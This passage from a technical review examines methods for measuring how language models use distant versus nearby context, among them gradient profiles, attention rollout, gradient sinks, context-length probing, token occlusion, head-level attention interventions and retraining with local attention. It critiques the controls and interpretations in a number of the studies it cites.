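
Here $r$ is the number of layers in which information travels through attention instead of the residual connection. The last token holds an extra $(1-\alpha)^H$, because its information can stay in place through all the layers. With 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and an attention weight of 0.1, the formula gives these shares:

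| Token | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| 20th | 0.4% |
| 1,024th | 0.023% |
| 2,047th | 0.010% |
| 2,048th (last) | 8.0% |

In an untrained model, the last five tokens together hold about 8% of the total, 33 times their share under an even spread, so the model can look strongly local. Almost all of this comes from the last token. The four before it hold only about a fifth of their even share, so leaving out the last token makes the same model appear to disfavor nearby text.

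Chowdhury argues that the middle of the text is a "dead zone" that deepens factorially with the number of layers. The formula supports this only for models without residual connections. With residual connections, the $r=1$ term gives every token the same minimum share. In the example, this term supplies nearly half of the middle token's share, and the tokens just before the last one have the lowest shares.

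Chowdhury averaged the trained model's profile over 200 texts. Training had spread high sensitivity from the last token to the final 10–15% of the text and increased the ratio between the highest and lowest sensitivity from about 100 to about 1,000. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the trained model's profile had sharp peaks at the joins, while the untrained model's stayed smooth. The sensitivity to neighbouring tokens and document boundaries therefore came from training, but high sensitivity at the two ends of the text didn't require it.

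In a separate run from random weights, sharp peaks appeared within about 50 training steps. Over 100 steps, the middle of the profile fell further relative to the last token. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the architecture's preference. That is plausible, but a trained model could also favour recent tokens because they are more useful, and the trained comparison covers only one small model. Chowdhury also cautions that the size of a derivative doesn't directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information.

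Herasimchyk and colleagues computed rollouts for trained ALiBi models without using any information about the words in the text. On one text collection, the distance between rollout and gradients was only 0.02 and 0.03 in two of the five models and between 0.11 and 0.15 in the others. Reproducing the broad shape of an average profile therefore takes little information about content. Chowdhury objects that the rollouts already reflect training because they take the strength of the residual connections from trained models. This is a good reason to run an untrained control as well.

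In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, 2026), untrained models with random weights were orders of magnitude more likely to predict some tokens than others, and traces of this preference survived training. The preferred tokens depend on the random weights. An untrained control should therefore average over several sets of weights and use the same target token as the trained model, rather than the token the untrained model predicts.

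### Scrambled text

Rahimi and colleagues compared their layer conductance profiles for eight natural texts and one story with its words shuffled, which destroys grammar and meaning but keeps the vocabulary. In every layer of all four models, the average correlation between texts was above 0.99. It was just as high with windows of 50 words instead of ten. They conclude that the profiles reflect stable structure inside the models rather than the content of the texts.

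A correlation this high is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlation ignores the size of a peak. For example, if the last of ten words holds 80% of the total in one profile and 30% in another, and the other nine words share the rest equally in both, the correlation between the profiles is exactly 1. Yet the last two words hold about 82% of the total in the first profile and 38% in the second. Comparing local shares directly would show whether shuffling changed them.

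The correlation is also high by design in the final layer, where only the last position can affect the prediction. In the other layers, averaging adds to the stability. Each profile covered hundreds of words, so cases where a particular distant word mattered would largely disappear.

Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that layer conductance is an approximation, but argue that the patterns' stability under shuffling suggests they don't come from the method. However, they used the same formula and the same baseline of zeros for every text, so any preference built into the method would appear in both the natural and shuffled profiles. Testing whether the patterns come from the model or the method would require a different method on the same windows. Kamp and colleagues' results show how much the choice of method can change the findings.

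Rahimi and colleagues also write in an appendix that the shuffled story confirms that the profiles come from the architecture. But a preference learned from ordinary text could also persist in shuffled text. The architecture alone could explain the profiles only if they also appeared in an untrained model, which Rahimi and colleagues didn't test. Their results do show that the average preference for recent words doesn't depend on the current text being grammatical.

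### Tasks that need every token

The controls so far test for preferences that shouldn't be there. A measure should also detect reliance on distant tokens when a task requires it. In the parity task, the model classifies a string of zeros and ones by whether the number of ones is even. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a correct model has to use every digit.

Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2023) applied their cumulative gradient measure to tasks of this kind in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*. These tasks are examples of regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can process. The cumulative gradient rose in a nearly straight line across the whole input, as it should when every token matters. On natural text, it rose mostly within a limited stretch of recent tokens.

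The model was RegularGPT, a modified transformer. At each layer, a position can attend to only a few others, and the gaps between them grow from layer to layer. The same layers repeat as many times as needed to cover the whole input. This design let the model solve parity: after training on strings of up to 40 digits, one version was 100% accurate on strings of 41 to 500. A standard transformer's best result was 52.3%, barely above guessing. A model that can't solve the task can't serve as a positive control, because it may not use every digit. Tests of standard transformers should therefore stay within lengths at which the model is accurate.

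RegularGPT's architecture may also help to produce the straight line. Each digit can reach the last position by only one path, and all the paths pass through the same number of layers. Uniform attention would give them equal weight, apart from the effect of residual connections. An untrained RegularGPT might therefore have a fairly wide profile too, though Chi and colleagues don't report a profile for an untrained model. But the same design produced a local profile after training on natural text, so it doesn't force the profile to be wide. Together, the two results show that the measure can distinguish local from global reliance, at least in this architecture.

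### How predictable the text is from nearby words

A local profile on natural text could mean that transformers find nearby tokens easier to use, or simply that nearby words are the best evidence for the next one. Separating these explanations requires a measure of the text that doesn't involve the model under study. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, propose m-local entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token given only the $m-1$ tokens before it:

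$$H_m = \sum_{c} P(c)\, H(Y \mid c)$$

The sum runs over every possible sequence $c$ of $m-1$ tokens, $P(c)$ is how often that sequence occurs, and $H(Y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ after it. In the endless sequence AABBAABB..., each letter is followed by A and B equally often, so the 2-local entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The last two letters always determine the next one, so the 3-local entropy is 0. A model that predicts this sequence perfectly has to look back at least two letters, regardless of any position preference built into its architecture.

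Someya and colleagues changed the word order in about 200,000 newspaper sentences to make nearby words less informative. One version reversed each sentence, and others shuffled words within short stretches. In the strongest version, they rearranged the words in all sentences of the same length in the same way. Every change was reversible, so the total uncertainty of the text stayed the same.

| Text | 2-local entropy | 3-local entropy | 4-local entropy |
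|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 6.67 | 4.27 | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 6.98 | 4.39 | 2.98 |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 8.77 | 5.73 | 4.60 |

Four-layer transformers, each trained on one of 124 versions, had higher prediction error on versions with higher local entropy. The 4-local entropy accounted for 91.5% of the variation in error between versions, compared with 92.2% for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time. The preference for locally predictable text is therefore not unique to transformers. Both networks showed the same tendency on artificial languages from 225 randomly generated automata, for which local entropy can be calculated exactly.

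The entropy values for English are estimates from word-sequence counts. On artificial languages with known values, the estimates were off by an average of 1.5% for $m = 4$ and 7.6% for $m = 5$. English has a far larger vocabulary, and Someya and colleagues calculated the entropy on the same text they used to fit the counts. A word can therefore look certain to follow a rare sequence just because that sequence occurred only once. The values are more reliable for ranking versions of the text than for estimating how much each additional word contributes.

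The experiment measured how well models learned, not which tokens they used. It also found a correlation whose mechanism Someya and colleagues say they haven't identified. But researchers could use the texts for a direct test by training the same architecture on the original and shuffled versions and comparing the gradient profiles. If the profile stayed equally local when nearby words became less informative, the model's built-in position preference would be the better explanation. If it widened, much of the locality measured on ordinary English would come from the structure of the language.

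### Gradient sinks

Gradients can also concentrate on the first token of a text. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) call such a token a gradient sink. They compared the first token's gradient with the average for the next 31 positions. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in Qwen, Llama and GLM models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller models they trained.

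Attention sinks produce this concentration because attention weights also determine how gradients flow backwards. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to a head's output at position $t$, the gradient with respect to the value vector at position $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

A token that receives attention from many later positions also receives gradients from all of them, weighted by attention. Suppose 1,000 later positions each give the first token a weight of 0.6 and have gradients of length 1. If those gradients point in the same direction, their weighted sum has length 600. If their directions are unrelated, the length is typically about 19. The keys also add to this concentration of gradients, but Chen and colleagues found a larger peak in the value gradients.

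The 10- to 100-fold concentration on the first token could be much smaller in a gradient profile for a single prediction. Chen and colleagues instead used the training loss, which combines the predictions at every position. They also summed the gradients over a batch of texts before taking the norm, which favours positions whose gradients point the same way in different texts.

Gradient readings also depend on where you take the derivative. The large ratios are for gradients with respect to the normalised vectors that enter the attention block. The first token's hidden state is often extremely large before normalisation, so backpropagating through that step shrinks its gradient sharply. When Chen and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to the hidden states themselves, the attention block usually changed the gradient's size very little. Differentiating with respect to normalised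 vectors makes tokens with different scales comparable, but can also make a gradient sink much more prominent.

Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by training models in which short value vectors pass back less gradient. This mainly affects sink tokens, which tend to have short value vectors. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6, while the attention sinks remained. The first token's hidden states also became much smaller. They shrank similarly when the researchers changed only the backward calculation, not the value vectors, which supports the idea that models learn these large hidden states in response to the concentrated gradients.

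The first token's gradient can vary widely even when attention to it is strong, so removing this attention sink from an attention score doesn't correct a gradient score for the same model. The first token's share of the gradient needs to be reported separately, just as its attention weight does.

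## Testing the readings by changing the input or the model

A model may be able to do without a word that has a large gradient, and it may need one that receives little attention. Researchers test such cases with interventions: they change the input or the model and record how the output responds. The main interventions answer different questions:

| Intervention | What a change in the output shows | What can mislead |
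|---|---|---|
| Shorten the context | The removed text adds something to the text that remains | Nearby text gets the credit for information that both parts contain |
| Blank or replace tokens | The output depends on those tokens, given the others | The new input may be unlike anything in the training data |
| Move relevant information | The model uses the same information better at some positions | The surrounding text changes too |
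| Change a head's attention | The output depends on where that head attends | Other parts of the model may compensate |
| Retrain with local attention | How well a model can do the task this way | The new model may work differently from the original |

### Shortening the context

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, gave language models only the last $c$ tokens of a text, for every $c$ from 1 to 1,023. The method needs nothing but the model's output probabilities. To measure what a shorter context loses, they compare its prediction $p_c$ with the full-context prediction $p_{\text{full}}$:

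$$D_c = \sum_w p_{\text{full}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(w)}{p_c(w)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $D_c$ is zero if the two predictions are identical. A token's importance score is the fall in $D_c$ when the context grows by one token to include it. For example, in a story passage that ends with a character "mortally afraid of birds", the prediction of "birds" changed sharply when the context grew to include words such as "owl".

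A single run of the model covers many context lengths, because it predicts the second token of the input from one token of context, the third from two, and so on. Running the model once from each token of the document therefore gives a prediction for every combination of target token and context length.

Cífka and Liutkus tested three models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, on eight documents. Most of the improvement in average loss came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest class of words to predict from short contexts, but they became easier to predict than common nouns at 162 tokens, and their predictions kept improving with longer contexts.

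A high score means that a token adds information that the text after it doesn't already provide, not that the token is important by itself. This favours nearby tokens when cues are redundant. In the earlier example with a near and a far cue for "are", including the near cue lowers $D_c$ from 3.05 to 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for the far cue. The near cue gets 98% of the total, although either cue alone would have the same effect.

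An input that starts in the middle of a document resembles text the models were often trained on. Developers usually join training documents together and cut them into pieces of fixed length, so many pieces begin mid-sentence.

Vakilian and colleagues instead kept the full text in place and blocked attention to its earlier part, so the later tokens keep their positions. The block has to apply at every later position, because if it applied only at the last one, the hidden states of the other later tokens would still carry information from the blocked text. With rotary encoding, which depends only on the distance between tokens, a complete block should give the same result as using the later text alone, apart from any special token at the start.

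### Does distant text keep helping?

Vakilian and colleagues found that the last 96 tokens were usually enough for the model's top prediction to be correct and confident. Two later studies measured average loss instead and found that it kept falling with much longer contexts.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters changed with context length. On web text, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poems, it seemed to level off. They also followed one model through training and found that its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. The same model can therefore look more local early in training than at the end.

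In this study, a longer context also meant a later position in the text, so part of the improvement could have come from later passages being easier to predict. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, removed this problem by keeping the target fixed. They chose several points in each document, gave Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 models different amounts of the preceding text, and scored the same 32 tokens each time. The gain from doubling the context from $C$ to $2C$ followed a power law:

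$$\Delta(C \to 2C) \propto C^{-\eta}, \qquad \eta > 0$$

Each doubling of the context helped less than the one before, but extra text helped the models at every length tested. The method is less suited to windows of two or five tokens, because when the model predicts the last token of the 32-token target, it has the 31 earlier target tokens as context, even if it started with almost none.

A short context can be enough for most of a model's top predictions even when distant text still improves its average loss. Suppose each doubling of the context brings 80% of the gain of the previous one. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens then brings 26% of the gain from going from 64 to 128, but it adds 64 times as many tokens, so each added token contributes only 0.4% as much. Together, though, the doublings from 128 to 8,192 tokens bring about three times the gain of going from 64 to 128. Most of this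 gain can come from small changes in probability that leave the top prediction the same.

The results of Vakilian and colleagues' stricter test, which compares whole probability distributions, also depend on what counts as enough. In shorter texts, the distribution of necessary lengths was U-shaped, with many predictions needing either a small part of the text or nearly all of it.

Their decoding experiment suggests that models sometimes give distant text too little weight. The method compares the model's prediction from the last 32 tokens with its prediction from the full context. Where the two differ strongly, it raises the probability of tokens that the longer context supports. This improved answers on question-answering tests.

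Shortening the context removes both words and their order. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) separates the two by comparing the last $c$ tokens in their original order with the same tokens shuffled. The difference measures how much order helps beyond the words themselves. It includes the effect of nearby order as well as distant order, because shuffling also puts random words directly before the target. Shuffling only the distant tokens and leaving the last few in place would test distant order more directly.

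### Blanking or replacing tokens

Shortening the input always removes the most distant text first. To test a particular token, researchers can blank or replace it and record the change in the output. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion, which masks or replaces each token or group of tokens in turn, and ReAgent, which substitutes plausible alternatives.

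How we change a nearby word can determine whether it looks important. If we delete "cabinet" from "The keys to the cabinet", the text ends in "the", and neither "are" nor "is" can follow. The probability of "are" drops sharply, so "cabinet" looks essential. If we instead replace "cabinet" with "drawer", "are" is still the right verb and its probability should barely change. The deletion measures the model's reliance on having a noun there, so we need the replacement to measure its reliance on "cabinet" in particular.

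This kind of damage affects nearby tokens most, because a gap just before the prediction breaks the phrase the model has to continue. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reduces the problem on a question-answering test and a sentiment test by removing tokens only from the supporting paragraph or review. This works well for testing reliance on distant text, but it can't measure reliance on the words just before the answer.

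Herasimchyk and colleagues used a vector of zeros in their blank-out test, which keeps every other token at its position but corresponds to no word. Liu and colleagues also used zeros to evaluate their gradient scores. They blanked the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. As a check, they repeated the test with padding tokens, which also keep the length unchanged.

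The two scores that cover the whole prediction matched or beat scores for a specific target in most settings, even though the test measured only the target's probability. Liu and colleagues compared their methods with random blanking, among other baselines. A ranking that listed the latest tokens first would be a harder baseline to beat, because blanking those tokens can ruin almost any prediction.

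A small effect can also be misleading. If a model can reconstruct a missing word from its neighbours, blanking the word has little effect, even if the model uses the word when it is present. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid unnatural inputs by leaving the input unchanged. They split the output logits into one part for each input token and a remainder that belongs to no token. Subtracting a token's part and recomputing the softmax gives the probabilities without that token's contribution. The split is exact for the given text because it reuses the attention weights, normalisation factors and slopes of the feed-forward units from the original run.

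In a language model with 125 million parameters, Oh and Schuler's importance scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms, though more strongly with gradient norms. First-layer attention weights matched the scores better than those from later layers, which are computed after the hidden states have mixed information from several tokens. Oh and Schuler point out that, unlike gradient norms, their measure doesn't saturate when predictions are confident.

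Holding the attention weights fixed also leaves out part of a token's effect. In the toy version of "The keys to the cabinet", "cabinet" carries no plural evidence, so subtracting its contribution leaves the output at 0.73. Deleting the word raises the output to 1.46, because its attention shifts to the remaining tokens, including "keys". Deletion measures the effect of this shift as well as what the token adds to the sum, which is all that subtraction measures.

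### Moving relevant information

Moving a piece of information within the input tests whether a model can use it equally well at different distances. In a 2026 ICML paper, Piskorz and colleagues found that this test and gradients gave conflicting results for diffusion language models. Accuracy fell steadily as the relevant examples moved away from the question, but the gradient profiles were U-shaped.

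The accuracy test kept the relevant examples together, but the gradient test mixed them at random with a larger number of distractors from an unrelated task. The early part of the prompt in the gradient test therefore contained mostly distractors. A high gradient there doesn't show that the model extracted anything useful, because a distractor can also raise the gradient by interfering with the answer.

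Scaling the profiles also exaggerates their shape. Piskorz and colleagues subtracted each profile's lowest value and divided by its range, so every profile runs from 0 to 1. Average gradients of 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 would become 0.5, 0 and 1, even though the largest is only 20% above the smallest. One could test whether the two measures really disagree by taking gradients on the same prompts as the accuracy test, separately for relevant examples and distractors.

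Other results in the study suggest that the arrangement isn't the whole explanation. In the base version of LLaDA-MoE, a third diffusion model, accuracy hardly depended on where the relevant examples were, but the gradients were still larger at both ends of the prompt. Gradients and accuracy also didn't match when the researchers added mask tokens, the placeholders that a diffusion model fills in. With 50 extra masks, the average gradient per mask was about 50 times that of an ordinary token in the base versions of both LLaDA and Dream. Yet extra masks lowered LLaDA's accuracy by up to 23 percentage points and Dream's by about 6.

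Piskorz and colleagues added full stops instead of masks to check whether any long string of repeated tokens would have lowered accuracy as much. LLaDA's accuracy fell by at most 3 points. Controls like this separate the effect of a particular change from the effect of an unusual input.

They also moved the question. When it was in the middle of the prompt, accuracy was highest with the relevant examples close to it rather than at the end of the prompt. The diffusion models therefore favoured text near the prediction, wherever that was. In a causal model, the prediction always comes last, so the same experiment couldn't separate the effect of being near the prediction from the effect of being late in the prompt.

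### When models neglect the nearest text

The part of a prompt nearest the answer isn't always the most useful to a model. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 causal language models multiple-choice questions about a passage. They placed the passage either before the question and answer options or after them, right before the answer. Average accuracy on four tests was almost 15 points lower with the passage last.

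Ok and Lee multiplied each token's gradient by its input vector and calculated the passage's share of the total. The share was 80% when the passage came first and 34% when it came last. Consistent with the lower share, removing the passage from the passage-last prompts hardly changed accuracy, so the models made little effective use of the text closest to the answer.

The causal mask explains this. With the passage last, the model computes the hidden states of the options before it reads the passage, so they can't include any evidence from it. Only the tokens after the options can combine the two. Ok and Lee tested this explanation by blocking or restoring the route between them:

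| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, options' hidden states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

Results from BERT and similar encoders provide further support. These models have two-way attention, so the options can attend to the passage in either order, and the average gap between the two orders was only 0.02 points.

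The size of the effects is harder to interpret. Blocking attention lowered accuracy to 12 points below the passage-last level, even though the options had no access to the passage in either case. The extra loss probably comes from disrupting a model that normally has this route available, so the 27-point drop overstates how much the passage's information contributes. The gradient share is also hard to interpret, because it still assigned a third of the attribution to a passage whose removal made little difference to accuracy. Both kinds of evidence indicate that the same prompt makes better use of the passage, but the gradient share doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the passage.

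### Changing what a head attends to

Researchers can also leave the input alone and change the attention weights. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish three things that people may mean when they say that a head has a function:

- The head attends to a relation, such as from a pronoun to the noun it refers to. Its average attention weight measures this.
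- The task needs the head to attend to that relation. Accuracy then falls when the researchers reduce the weight to 0.01.
- Attending more to the relation would help. Accuracy then rises when they increase the weight to 0.99.

To give a set $Y$ of $n$ tokens a total weight of $C$, the method replaces each of their raw scores with

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \log\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)}\sum_{k \notin Y} e^{s_{ik}}\right)$$

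and leaves the other raw scores unchanged. In the running example, giving "keys" a weight of 0.99 raises its raw score from 1 to about 7.1. The weight of "cabinet" falls from 0.50 to 0.006. If the output gets worse, the reason may be that the head lost "cabinet", and not that attending to "keys" is harmful. Maka and colleagues therefore regard improvements as easier to interpret than losses.

They applied the method to translation problems that depend on context. The right German pronoun for English "it", for example, depends on the gender of the noun it stands for, which may be in an earlier sentence. The models had to give the correct translation a higher probability than versions with a wrong word.

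A head's average attention did not reliably indicate its effect on accuracy. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, a language model that can translate, some heads attended strongly to a relevant word, but intervening on them did not significantly change accuracy. For two of these heads, Maka and colleagues tried attention weights from 0.01 to 0.99 and found no significant change at any setting. They suggest that these heads are redundant because other heads attend to the same words, but they did not test this by changing several heads together.

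Trying every combination of head and relation in the small EuroLLM model takes 3,840 evaluations, so Maka and colleagues used gradients to decide which combinations to try. They differentiated a loss with respect to the attention weights and kept the sign, which a gradient norm discards. A positive score predicts that more attention would help.

Their preferred loss compares the probability of the correct word with that of the most likely wrong one and counts only the examples that the model gets wrong. They judged each loss by its average precision, which is 1 if all the combinations that improve accuracy rank above all the others. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the fraction of combinations that improve accuracy.

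| Model and test | Plain likelihood | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.005 | 0.54 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.001 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.020 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.012 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German verbs | 0.356 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.036 | 0.45 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing the correct word with a wrong one. A simpler contrastive loss, which also counts correctly answered examples, already scored 0.42 in the first row. Plain likelihood can reward a head for making the correct pronoun more likely relative to the whole vocabulary, even if the wrong pronoun gains just as much. Yin and Neubig found the same problem with gradients of a single logit.

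The gradients were useful only as averages over many examples. When Maka and colleagues varied a head's attention weight, the average gradient changed steadily, but the gradients for individual examples changed size irregularly and even switched sign. So a gradient for one sentence is weak evidence of what a large change in a head's attention would do.

The rankings also predict which heads would help if they attended more. The unchanged model may still need a head that ranks low, because a head that already attends perfectly to the right word has no room to improve. To test whether a model needs its local heads, we would have to lower their attention weight inside the window and check whether accuracy falls.

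### Compensation by other parts of the model

A head may contribute to the unchanged model even if lowering its weight has no effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from a language model with 410 million parameters. The surviving retrieval heads then contributed less, a group of backup heads contributed more, and other heads that normally suppress copying became less active.

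Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by first removing the main components for a task, then measuring how much more the removal of each remaining component matters than it did in the intact model. A head that made no difference there can become essential once the main components are gone. In a task where the model has to complete a sentence by choosing the right name from two, adding the backups to the list of relevant heads lowered the list's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

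Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main components are gone. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent compensation is already present in the unchanged model. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference, and a later unit always subtracts 30% of what the head adds. Removing the head takes away both the 5 and the −1.5, so the logit difference falls by only 3.5. The later unit follows the same rule before and after the removal, even though it appears to compensate for the missing head.

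They tested this in four language models that judged statements as true or false. Instead of only removing the main signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (the original value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). If a later component follows a fixed rule, its contribution to the answer should change along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

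Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of them, the slope was negative, so they counteracted the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise.

The researchers had selected components connected to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions don't describe the whole model. In GPT-2's version of the two-name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, so some backups may work differently. Either way, the effect of removing one head can be much smaller than its contribution to the unchanged model.

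The same experiments show why setting a value to zero isn't the same as removing its information. Suppose a unit has a value of 8 for true statements and 4 for false ones. A value of 6, halfway between, carries no information about whether a statement is true. Setting the unit to 0 moves it well past the value for false statements, to $\lambda = -3$, and may push the model towards the wrong answer. Using an average value or one from another input changes the signal by a different amount. Replacing a token's vector with zeros raises the same problem.

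A fair test of a local head therefore uses more than one replacement value and also removes other heads that attend to the same window. If the output changes only when several of them are removed, the model relies on the window but not on any one head.

### Retraining with local attention

Retraining a model with restricted attention gives the whole model a chance to adapt to the restriction. After measuring attention and gradients, Pande and colleagues trained new translation models in which some or all of the encoder's heads could pass on information only from nearby tokens. In the fully local version, some of the eight heads in each layer were limited to a single token one or two positions away, others to a band of up to two tokens on either side, and two to the current token.

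They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations:

| Encoder | English to Russian | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| All heads unrestricted | 29.09 | 30.01 |
| Two local heads per layer | 29.37 | 30.78 |
| Four local heads per layer | 29.34 | 30.83 |
| All heads local | 28.95 | 30.12 |

Making every encoder head local lowered the score by 0.14 points in Russian and raised it by 0.11 in German. Differences this small could easily come from random variation between training runs. The mixed encoders scored highest in both languages, so the results aren't evidence that distant attention was useless.

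Pande and colleagues also pre-trained versions of BERT with a window of two or six tokens on either side in all 144 heads, then trained them on four language-understanding tasks:

| Task | Unrestricted | Window of two | Window of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions | 90.9 | 90.05 | 90.46 |
| Sentiment | 91.8 | 89.75 | 90.65 |
| Labelled MNLI (inference) | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.15 |
| Question answering | 90.8 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

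With a window of two, the losses ranged from 0.85 to 3.1 points. It is unclear which task was third, because the results table lists MNLI while the text describes MRPC, a paraphrase test.

These experiments show that a model can learn to do well with local attention in its encoder. They don't show what the original models relied on, because the new models learned different weights. A model might use a direct connection to a distant word when it has one, and learn to pass the same information along in several steps when it doesn't. To test the original model, we would need to apply the restriction without retraining. When Ghaddar and colleagues did this to the most local half of the heads in a small Qwen3 model, the model lost most of its ability to find facts in long texts. That was a different model and a harder test of distant information, but it shows how much the result can depend on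 whether the model is retrained.

The translation models could also still use distant words. Information could travel up to 12 positions in either direction over the six encoder layers, and the decoder, which writes the translation, had no local restriction. BLEU may also miss some of the damage because, as Maka and colleagues point out, it is insensitive to errors in the few words that depend on context, such as pronouns.

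The restriction itself was incomplete. Pande and colleagues applied the mask after the softmax, so distant tokens still affected the weights of nearby ones. For a token $j$ inside the window $W_i$, the two possible orders give

$$\text{mask after: } \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\text{all } k} e^{s_{ik}}} \qquad\qquad \text{mask before: } \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in W_i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

In the running example, suppose the window contains only "the" and "cabinet". If the mask is applied after the softmax, their weights are 0.18 and 0.50. Replacing "keys" with a word that has a raw score of 3 instead of 1 would lower these weights to 0.08 and 0.23, even though the new word is outside the window. If the mask were applied before the softmax, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73 with either word.

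The head can't pass on the distant word's value vector, but the size of its output still depends on how strongly the words outside the window match the query. This could matter for the BERT results. With a window of two, value vectors from more than 24 positions away can't reach the first position, which BERT classifiers normally use to make their prediction. Any information from those tokens would have to get there through the softmax. Applying the mask before the softmax would block this route and show how much of the accuracy depends on it.
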